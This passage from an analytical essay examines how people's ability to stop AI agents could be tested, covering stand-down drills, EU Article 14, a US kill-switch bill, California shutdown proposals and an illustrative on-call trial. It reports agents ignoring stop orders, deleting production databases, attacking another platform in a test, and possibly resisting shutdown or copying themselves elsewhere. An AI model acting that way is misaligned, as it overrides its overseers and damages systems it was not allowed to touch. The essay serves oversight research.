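The 340 unused stops matter most for testing people, although some were legal powers rather than buttons. Perez gives an example from outside AI of people failing to use even a very simple control. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another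 rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two accidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign made the difference.

Trained people may also fail to act. Perez cites aviation research in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon the landing. The pilots knew how to break off the approach and had a working way to do it, so the failure was in their decision, and better controls would not fix it.

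### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before trusting agents with access. The organisation orders agents working as a team to stop, then checks that they have lost access to all systems and ceased all activity. The article cites an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes them as research systems with reduced safeguards, but the case suggests that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

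A stand-down drill tests the fifth step well because it checks whether the activity has ended, not just whether the agent has acknowledged the order. A similar drill for freezes might have exposed the problem at Replit before any data was lost. But the drill starts with the order to stop, after someone has noticed the problem, understood it and decided to intervene. It would not have helped PocketOS, where nobody had time to give an order.

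The drill may also be a poor test of how well people can stop an agent. The engineer who runs it probably knows the right command, so OpenClaw could have passed if the engineer had typed "stop", even though Yue's own wording failed. If staff schedule the drill for a Tuesday morning, they will be awake and expecting it, so the result won't show how an on-call employee copes with an alert at night.

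The drill can also leave out the skill of choosing the right agent. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a tool that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". If a company runs 50 agents, an overseer with a perfect stop button can still halt a harmless one, which is a false intervention, and leave the harmful one running, which is a miss.

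An agent can pass a stand-down drill because it is too easy to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on a stranger's instructions, so the drill would need to include orders from people without the authority to give them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC guidance that organisations should decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. That decision also affects the time budget, because an employee who has to find a manager first may lose several minutes.

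Organisations can depend less on a prompt human response by making a stop the default. Gulf News reports that when OpenAI's most severe monitoring alerts page responders, they have 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm. If they don't, the activity should be paused. The rule can't prevent harm that happens sooner, and the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. It also makes wrongly dismissing an alert a more important error, because a tired responder can keep a harmful agent running that way.

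## What do laws and standards require to be demonstrated?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to run stand-down drills or make a pause the default. A company that does neither may not learn that its stop controls fail until it needs them. Governments could require proof that people can stop an AI system in time, as they require proof that people can evacuate an airliner. So far, neither the EU's law on human oversight nor the shutdown bill introduced in the US House sets a time limit, a number of participants or a pass rule for testing the people who use the controls.

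### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The high-risk areas include parts of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). An agent that tidies one person's mailbox would probably fall outside these areas. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some automated decisions, but in less specific terms.

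The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider (which develops the system) can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer (which uses the system) to implement, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

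The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, starting with understanding the system's abilities and limits, monitoring it and detecting anomalies. A separate clause requires that they can interpret its output correctly. These clauses cover the first two steps of an intervention, noticing and understanding, but don't specify how often an overseer has to succeed. The technology employees in the web-agent experiment had a record of the agent's work and still accepted almost half of its wrong answers. A regulator would have to decide whether such a record "enables" people to detect errors.

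The clause on automation bias is less demanding, requiring only that overseers can remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system. That awareness may not change what they do. In the life-support experiment, nearly half of the rested students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite such a warning. A provider could show a similar warning on every screen without reducing the number of mistakes people accept.

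Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This wording fits credit scoring better than it fits AI agents. A bank employee can reject a score before anyone acts on it, but an agent may act immediately, for example by deleting a database, and it isn't obvious how far the duty to make "output" reversible covers actions the agent has already taken.

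Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. So a command that ends the conversation with an agent but lets a deletion it started continue would arguably not comply. But Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or say how quickly the system must reach one. A stop that takes a minute might be fine for a program that ranks job applicants but too slow for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

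The EU has postponed these requirements through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments included in the Act's text since July 2026. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

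The word "separately" matters. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability $m$. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both confirm it is

$$m^2$$

If $m$ were 30%, an invented value, two independent reviewers would let through 9% of false matches. If the second reviewer just followed the first, they would let through 30%. Two people who see the same confident verdict from the same system may also make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

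A second reviewer also makes it more likely that a correct match will be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, again independently, 19% of correct matches will be rejected by at least one of them. This effect may not be small, since most wrong final answers in the face-matching experiment came from people overruling a system that was right. The law sets the number of reviewers but does not set an acceptable rate for either kind of error.

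### The draft European standard

Article 14 leaves so much open that technical standards will largely determine what companies have to show. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

European standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, called prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute (DIN) published the English version on 7 August 2026. The comment period ended on 7 October, according to the page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the committee can still change the draft.

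The headings in the contents list published by DIN match many of the problems from the experiments and incidents. The risk management part has clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on overload, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The PocketOS deletion is presumably an example of the last. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review, and has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state.

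For biometric identification, one heading covers the independence of reviewers and another covers the "technical prevention" of unreviewed results. The latter suggests that software would block a match until people have reviewed it. Such a block would be more reliable than an instruction to wait, which is all Yue and Lemkin had.

One clause is called "Testing for automation bias". The contents list shows that the next topic starts on the same page, so the clause must be shorter than a page. A clause this short could require companies to run a test, but it could hardly describe one in as much detail as the lifejacket rules do. The contents list doesn't show whether the test needs human participants or what result would be acceptable.

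### Deliberate errors in Spain's guidance

Spain's AI regulator has suggested a way to test for automation bias. In non-binding guidance on Article 14, last revised in December 2025, AESIA (2025) recommends that high-risk systems include a "forced error mode", a built-in seeded fault that would test users' judgement and how far they trust the system.

In one of AESIA's running examples, a physical failure makes a smart insulin pump misread a patient's blood. The AI system then proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. In forced error mode, a hospital might feed a false reading into a simulated patient's record and see whether the doctor on duty questions the dose. The simulation would have to be separate from any real pump so that the test couldn't deliver a dangerous dose.

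A built-in mode, unlike a single trial before sale, lets the deployer test its own staff on its own work as often as it likes. But staff who know about the mode may become suspicious for a while, as the programmers probably did after seeing their first results. The mode also tests people only on errors that somebody thought to include.

AESIA also recommends training everyone who works with the system and then evaluating whether they have absorbed the training. A doctor could define automation bias correctly in a written examination and still fail to resist it in practice, so the forced-error test would still be needed.

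### Checklists or tests with people?

Langer and colleagues see two main ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could go through a checklist, or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure how well they do. The table gives examples of what each method could establish. Some of the checklist entries come from Langer and colleagues, and the rest are illustrations:

| Requirement | What a checklist can confirm | What a test with people can measure |
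|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | The overseer has had training on the system's limits | Share of seeded faults noticed, and how soon |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Someone has told the overseer about it | How often people accept wrong advice |
| Interpret the output | The interface includes an explanation | Whether people draw the right conclusion from it |
| Override | The overseer has the control and permission to use it | Wrong decisions corrected, and right ones left alone |
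| Stop in a safe state | A stop button exists | Time from the first sign of trouble to the safe state |

One argument for checklists is that they are fairer to companies. With a checklist, a business knows what it has to do before it spends any money, and its competitors have to meet the same terms. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choices after the fact. The uncertainty would be worst for small businesses that can't afford a compliance department, and might put them off using AI at all.

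Auditors using checklists can also find dangers that a trial would miss. They can ask whether the test and live databases are separate, or whether customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion. Both questions address failures that people couldn't have prevented by reacting faster. Auditors can identify a missing stop mechanism just as easily, without recruiting 15 participants for a trial.

But OpenClaw would have satisfied all three of Langer and colleagues' sample items, even on the day it ignored Yue's orders to stop. It had a stop command, and Yue, an AI safety professional, presumably knew about the limits of AI systems and the danger of trusting them too much.

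Tests with people measure what the law is trying to achieve. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions. Researchers could also compare several designs. An auditor filling in a form would have counted both the flowchart and the checklist in the web-agent experiments as explanations, but people caught far more wrong answers with the checklist.

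The main objections to such tests are the resources they require and their narrow scope. The tests need people who know how to design experiments and interpret the results, and Langer and colleagues warn that reliable conclusions may take several studies. Results may not carry over from one workplace to another or even, as in the coding experiment, from one fault to another.

It is also unclear how long a result stays valid. Langer and colleagues ask whether testers would have to repeat a study after every update or change of staff. If a provider updated its model six times a year and tested 15 people from each of two user groups each time, it would need 180 participants a year. The FAA avoids this by expecting a new evacuation trial only after certain design changes. That approach is harder to apply to AI, because an updated model may make new kinds of mistake even if the screen looks the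 same.

Some of the law's aims have no agreed right answer to test against. Failing to subtract a refund is clearly an error, but whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly depends on the definition of fairness. Langer and colleagues note that a system can't satisfy all the definitions at once. Experimenters who plant an unfair decision in a test therefore have to choose a definition first, and a participant who disagrees with it will appear to have missed the fault.

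Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests on people, for example by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it wouldn't help in a case like OpenClaw's, where the checklist would have given a clear but wrong result. The severity of the possible harm is a better basis for deciding when to test people. The FDA already uses it to decide which tasks a medical device test must include, and a small company wouldn't have to run experiments on a low-stakes tool just because its checklist result was unclear.

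### The AI Kill Switch Act

US proposals focus on whether a company can shut down its own model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

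The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain a "technical capability" to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, because an abrupt shutdown might disrupt a hospital or power grid that depends on the model.

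If a serious incident occurred, the department could order a company to take any of the four actions. Serious incidents would include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so. The government would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

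The U.S. House of Representatives bill specifies a check on shutdown only after a real shutdown order. The bill doesn't require a rehearsal, let alone a trial in which employees have to find the right control at night. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them, but the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so a company wouldn't have to report that its model resisted shutdown in a drill.

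Under another provision, a technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults and repair them, but it might also excuse a company whose shutdown system fails the first time anyone needs it.

Even a perfect company-wide switch would do little for most overseers. Someone watching an agent delete files needs to stop that agent within seconds, and can't ask the developer to cut off every customer. The bill addresses a different danger, a model that threatens the public, where a slower and much broader stop may be appropriate.

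The Indian Express (2026) reports critics' objections that a built-in off switch might not work because AI systems run in many data centres with backups, and that hackers might exploit it. A drill could test both objections by checking whether any copy keeps running after a shutdown order and whether the system rejects an order from an impostor.

The same article described the bill as stalled in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it. The idea may do better in the new Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches could attract large majorities from both parties, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls. A two-thirds majority in both chambers could override a presidential veto.

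### California's plan for verified shutdown

California has come closer to asking for a demonstration. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation that would keep verifying that the switch works. The order didn't itself require any company to have one. It revived part of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

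The agency's report recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

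The procedures described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* would include halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers. Independent bodies would test the procedures periodically, partly to make sure that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. However, models already running on outside servers are hard to disable, according to the article.

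These tests would provide evidence of whether the command takes effect, which is the fifth step of an intervention. They could also test the staff if the verifier chose the time, gave no warning, and timed the staff's response from the first alert.

The result also depends on who does the checking. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose their own, and that it revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. Aircraft evacuation trials have a similar weakness when the manufacturer's employees act as passengers.

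According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could use the proposed emergency power only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After a shutdown, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

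None of this is law yet. UA.News reports that the recommendations aren't binding and that California currently has no power to order such a shutdown. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". The independent verifiers will take longer, because the state first has to publish the criteria for becoming one, and Newsom's order gives it until 1 May 2027 to do so.

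## How could an AI oversight tool be put through a comparable trial?

The EU's rules and California's plans do not specify how to test the person who has to press the button. The older trials provide most of what such a test would need. An example with an invented company, product and trial figures shows how the parts could fit together. In it, an on-call engineer is woken at night and has to notice that an AI agent is damaging the company's live systems, then stop the agent.

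### The fault and the time budget

An online shop uses an agent to move its customer records to a new database over several weeks. The agent copies a batch of records, checks the copies and deletes the originals. Monitoring software tracks the agent and calls the engineer on duty if something looks unusual. The product on trial is the phone app that receives these calls. It shows what the agent is doing and has one button to pause it and another to halt it.

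One night the agent starts deleting originals it hasn't copied. The shop's storage service keeps deleted records for 10 minutes before erasing them, so the time budget $T$ is 10 minutes. The monitoring software needs about a minute to detect the pattern and place the call. Like nuclear regulators, the testers also set aside a margin, here 2 minutes, for difficulties the trial leaves out, such as a weak phone signal or a crying baby. That leaves 7 minutes from the first ring.

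Stopping the agent doesn't save the records, because the storage service would keep erasing them on schedule. The pause and halt buttons therefore have to suspend the erasing too, and the timer runs until the erasing stops. If a button stopped the agent immediately but not the erasing, every participant would fail.

Ten minutes is generous. For something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, there would be no point in running the trial.

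### Participants, training and conditions

The participants are engineers who already work on-call shifts at companies other than the app's maker and have never used the app. They get the same training that customers will get, an hour with one practice stop, and then wait two weeks before their first shift so that the trial allows for some forgetting. The testers accept heavy sleepers, since customers will employ them too, but exclude people for whom broken sleep would be a medical risk.

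The testers randomly assign 93 people to be on call at home at night and another 93 to be on call at work during the day, when they are rested but busy with something else. If both groups do badly, the app is probably hard to use in general. If only the night group does badly, the app is too hard to use for someone who has just woken up, and larger text or a shorter message might help.

For up to two weeks, participants can open the app whenever they like and see the agent working normally, because trust builds with experience. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Each participant gets one, two or three calls about something harmless, such as an unusually large batch, before the call about the real fault. Participants don't know how many calls to expect or whether there will be a fault. The night group's calls come between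 1 and 5 a.m., and a wristband gives a rough record of whether the person was asleep.

The agent works on a copy of the shop's systems and follows a script, so everyone given a particular fault sees the same actions. A trial with only one fault would be unreliable, because the share of programmers who fixed a hidden fault in the coding experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The testers therefore prepare six faults, such as the agent copying records into the wrong customers' accounts, and give each one to 15 or 16 people per group. Every fault leaves people the same 10 minutes to respond.

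The app records when the participant answers, opens the details, presses a button and reaches a safe state, so researchers can see where people get stuck. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, similarly timed each stage of drivers' responses when they had to avoid an obstacle. They used video to time the first sign of surprise, the first touch of the wheel and the start of steering, and a signal from the car to time the braking. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage.

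Each participant also sends a colleague a short message saying what went wrong, because someone can press the right button promptly without understanding the problem. The next day, a tester interviews the participant about any hesitation or mistake.

### Only the first fault is a surprise

Only each engineer's first result resembles an ordinary night, because after the first fault participants know that the agent can fail and roughly what failure looks like. Giving each engineer ten faults would therefore be less realistic, though much cheaper, than giving each engineer one.

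*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments built around a single surprise. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary car about three seconds away, and the automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

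The drivers had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Those who crashed had seen the object but didn't realise that they had to respond to it. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, according to Pipkorn and colleagues. In related work, drivers of an automated car received a request to take over before the same event, and none of them crashed.

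A second obstacle would not have revealed this misunderstanding, because anyone who has watched the automation ignore one object will probably brake for the next. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the experiment. Slides from the automated-driving project L3Pilot (2020) put the average reduction at 1 second, which is a lot when many takeovers last only two or three seconds.

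The illustrative trial therefore counts one fault per person. It can't test the same engineer both rested and woken, because the second fault wouldn't be a surprise. After the counted fault, the testers can run several more faults with the same person to look for weak points in the app, as long as they leave those results out of the pass rate.

### How many people, and how many misses

Suppose the regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of engineers would fail to stop the agent in time. By the same calculation as for a perfect score, 59 people would all have to succeed. If the rule allows one failure, the testers need enough people to make a result that good unlikely when the true failure rate $p$ is 5%:

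$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} \leq 0.05$$

The first term is the chance of no failures among $n$ people, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The smallest $n$ that works is 93. Looser limits need far fewer people:

| Failure rate to rule out | People needed if nobody fails | People needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |

Allowing one failure makes the trial fairer to good products. If 1% of engineers can't use an app in time, it has a 76% chance of passing with 93 people and one failure allowed, up from 55% with 59 people and none allowed. But the app has to pass with both the night group and the day group, which lowers its chance to about 58%. A maker who wants to be reasonably sure of passing needs a lower failure rate, such as 0.5%, which gives about an 85% chance of passing with both groups.

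The illustrative rule allows one miss in each group of 93. Most current tools would probably fail it, judging by the approval experiment, in which people with the best prompt still approved 24% of unsafe requests. A regulator could reasonably start with a miss rate limit of 20%, which requires only 22 people per group, and tighten it as the tools improve. The FAA similarly tightened its time limit for evacuations.

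### Why false interventions count too

An engineer who halted the agent at every call would never miss a fault, but the shop would lose a night's work each time, and someone would probably soon switch the calls off.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to measure sensitivity, or how well people can tell errors from normal output, separately from response bias, or how readily they report an error when they aren't sure. A simple catch rate combines the two.

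Sensitivity, written $d'$, compares the share of faults that people catch, $H$, with the share of normal cases in which they intervene, $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. If engineers catch 80% of faults and halt the agent at 20% of harmless calls, $d'$ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. If they halt it equally often for faults and harmless calls, $d'$ is 0, because their decisions don't depend on whether there is a fault.

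Three invented apps show why both rates matter:

| App | Faults caught | False interventions | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| C | 95% | 60% | 1.39 |

App C's users are worse than app A's at telling faults from harmless events. They catch more faults only because they halt the agent so often, so a trial that scored only catches would rank app C first. If app A's users halted the agent readily enough to catch 95% of faults too, their false intervention rate would rise to about 48%, still below the 60% for app C's users.

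The two problems also need different fixes. When sensitivity is low, the app should show better evidence, such as a list of deleted records that have no copy. When people can see the evidence but hesitate, making it easier to be cautious may help more. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an intervention, unlike an emergency stop, should normally let the system resume afterwards. In one example, a driver stops a self-parking car until a group of small children has passed.

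The app's pause button serves this purpose. Engineers can pause the agent at a harmless call, check the situation and let it continue without this counting as a false intervention, but halting the agent or leaving it paused until morning does count. If nearly everyone pauses first, the software might as well pause the agent before ringing. The trial would then test whether engineers know when to let the agent resume.

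The illustrative rule allows at most 5 of the 93 people in each group to make a false intervention at their first harmless call. If exactly 5 do, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 11%. This limit is looser than the one on misses because losing a night's work is less serious than losing customers' records. An app that only just met both limits would have a $d'$ of about 3.9, more than twice app A's. Engineers are unlikely to achieve that by reading logs at 3 a.m., so the app would have to make the difference between a fault and a harmless event obvious.

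If all 93 people catch the fault, $z(H)$ is infinite, so $d'$ has no usable value. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that would count this result as 92.5 out of 93.

How readily an engineer should intervene depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the best threshold in terms of the value of each possible outcome. In a simplified form that counts only the costs of mistakes, it is

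$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{normal})}{P(\text{fault})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false intervention}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

An engineer should intervene when the evidence is at least $\beta$ times as likely to appear with a fault as without one. Suppose that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false intervention. If one call in 1,000 is about a real fault, $\beta$ is about 5, so the engineer should wait for fairly strong evidence. In the trial, one call in three is about a real fault on average, and $\beta$ is 0.01. A participant who worked out those odds would be right to halt the agent at the slightest suspicion, and people would then catch a larger share of faults in the trial than they do at work. This is a good reason not to tell participants how many faults to expect.

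### Matching the impairment to the workplace

A phone call at 3 a.m. is a realistic test for an on-call engineer, but not for someone who oversees an agent in a factory. The conditions should come from the place where people will use the product:

| Setting | What the agent does | Impairment to include | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at home | Changes live systems | Waking at night, small phone screen | The same call during a working day |
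| Factory floor | Directs robots and conveyors | Work gloves, noise, ear protection | Bare hands in a quiet room |
| Hospital ward | Schedules medication | Interruptions, other alarms | The same alert without interruptions |
| Review office | Grades tests or assesses claims | A fast, steady workload | The same cases without a deadline |

In a noisy factory, a worker may not hear an alert. The L3Pilot slides report that drivers responded about equally quickly to sounds and vibrations, but were well over a second slower when the request was only visual. Factory workers may differ from drivers, but the result is a reason to test a vibrating wristband as well as a flashing light.

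On a hospital ward, the danger is that a nurse reads half an alert, goes to help a patient and forgets to come back. The testers could have an actor call for help a few seconds after the nurse opens an alert, and measure whether the nurse returns to it in time. Interruptions at random moments would often come when the nurse wasn't reading an alert.

Workload is the main difficulty for reviewers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. A trial without a deadline would not reveal that an interface works only when people have plenty of time.

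Whether the night trial should include alcohol depends on the employer's rules. Faas and colleagues summarise an argument that effective overseers must be in control of their own actions, and so neither tired nor drunk. An employer can forbid on-call staff to drink, though not to sleep. If customers enforce a ban on drinking, the trial can leave alcohol out. If engineers are on call every evening for months and nobody has told them not to drink, some will, so the trial should include alcohol.

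### Objections that a better trial can meet

Volunteers who keep a special phone by the bed for two weeks will suspect that something is going to happen. Long stretches of normal running weaken this suspicion, and the testers can include a few people who never get a fault, so that they can truthfully tell everyone that a fault may never come. Some suspicion will remain, so a pass shows how people perform when they are more watchful than usual. A failure is more informative, because if watchful volunteers fail with the app, bored employees would presumably do worse.

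Employers can reduce the problem further by testing staff during their ordinary work, with something like Spain's forced error mode. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. If an overseer misses one, the employer can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Staff who lose a bonus for each missed canary may also learn to halt the agent whenever anything looks odd, so employers need to count false interventions here as well.

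Deliberately impairing volunteers is an ethical problem, though a smaller one than in aviation, where evacuation trials injured hundreds of people. The main risks for the engineers are a night of poor sleep and a drowsy drive to work. The testers can limit the number of calls, pay for a taxi or a morning off, and let anyone withdraw by switching off the phone. Volunteers can consent to broken sleep and staged events without being told which events are staged. The test-track experiments took similar precautions, with a safety driver in the back seat and a car-shaped balloon as one of the obstacles. Where real conditions would be too dangerous, such as toxic fumes in a chemical plant, the testers have to rely on a time margin instead.

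Another objection is that a certificate soon goes out of date, because the maker of the agent may update its model every few weeks. The regulator could instead certify the app for a stated time budget. The shop's certificate, for example, would cover any agent that leaves at least 10 minutes between the first wrong action and permanent harm. After each update, automated tests would measure how quickly the new model can cause permanent harm and check that the halt button still brings everything to a safe state. The maker would need to test new volunteers only if the time budget became shorter, the screen changed or the agent gained new powers.

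This works less well if the model writes the alerts itself. A new version of the model might describe a dangerous deletion in more reassuring terms than the old one did, and the automated tests would probably not detect the difference. A simple fix is to have separate software write the alerts from the agent's recorded actions. If the maker won't do that, it could repeat a small trial after major updates. If the trial had 22 participants and allowed only one to fail, an app that one engineer in five can't use would be very unlikely to pass.

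Makers may also design their products to pass the test. The regulator wants some of this, since a bigger halt button helps every customer. But a maker that knows the six faults could build an app that recognises only those. An independent laboratory should therefore draw the faults from a large secret collection and publish each one after using it, so that makers can check the tests were fair. Varied tests may also make people better prepared. In one flight-simulator experiment, pilots who had trained on unpredictable and varied problems later coped better with an unexpected one.

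### Where automatic limits have to take over

A better trial can show that an agent leaves people too little time to oversee it, but the company then has to change the system around the agent, because the trial can't give people more time. Time is more likely to be too short with teams of agents. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems with several interacting agents, and that these systems may need guardrails that developers set before anyone uses the system.

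An automatic limit can make a slow human response good enough. Suppose the shop's storage service did not keep deleted records at all, so that every wrong deletion was permanent at once. If the agent deletes $r$ records a minute and the engineer stops it after $t$ minutes, the shop loses

$$r \times t$$

records. At 5,000 records a minute, an engineer who takes 8 minutes loses 40,000 of them. If the storage service refuses to delete more than 50 a minute, the same engineer loses 400. No amount of training would make the engineer 100 times faster. But the limit also slows the agent's legitimate work, so a company has to decide how long it is willing to wait for its new database.

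Another AI system could also act as the supervisor. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of such systems, the supervisor sees each irreversible action before the agent carries it out and may intervene once by substituting a different action. It is told that it will lose credit for letting a mistake through and for disturbing an agent that was going to succeed. An AI supervisor can respond far faster than someone who has to wake up first, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may well overlook the same mistakes.

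Real faults are also rarer and more varied than any set of planted ones. Trials can partly address this objection by taking faults from incident records and including some that develop slowly. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* describes a way to score how well people detect slow faults. Participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid that became less reliable without warning, and the analysis estimated how much worse the aid had to get before half of them would report a failure. In the shop, a slow fault might be the agent miscopying one record in 10,000 at first and one in 100 a week later.

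A sleeping engineer can't respond to a fault that the monitoring software doesn't report. Even people who are awake and watching tend to miss such faults. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised displays that sometimes raised false alarms or failed to flag a real problem. Participants missed the unflagged problems about 2.5 times as often as they missed the false alarms. They also did worse when they had more work.

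Warning software that is usually right may make people less careful when it is wrong. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied people using a computer aid to look for rare cancers in breast X-rays. They note that when such aids fail, people miss more cancers and also report more that aren't there. The shop's engineers might likewise trust the app when it gives no warning and stop looking at the agent's work.

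As Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do wrong. Engineers who catch all six planted faults may still miss a kind the testers didn't think of. An automatic limit on the agent can work even if nobody predicted why the agent would break it. For example, the storage service could refuse to delete any record that has no copy, which would prevent the loss in the first fault without waking anyone. But that rule wouldn't stop the agent from copying records into the wrong customers' accounts, so the shop would still need an engineer who can wake up and halt it.
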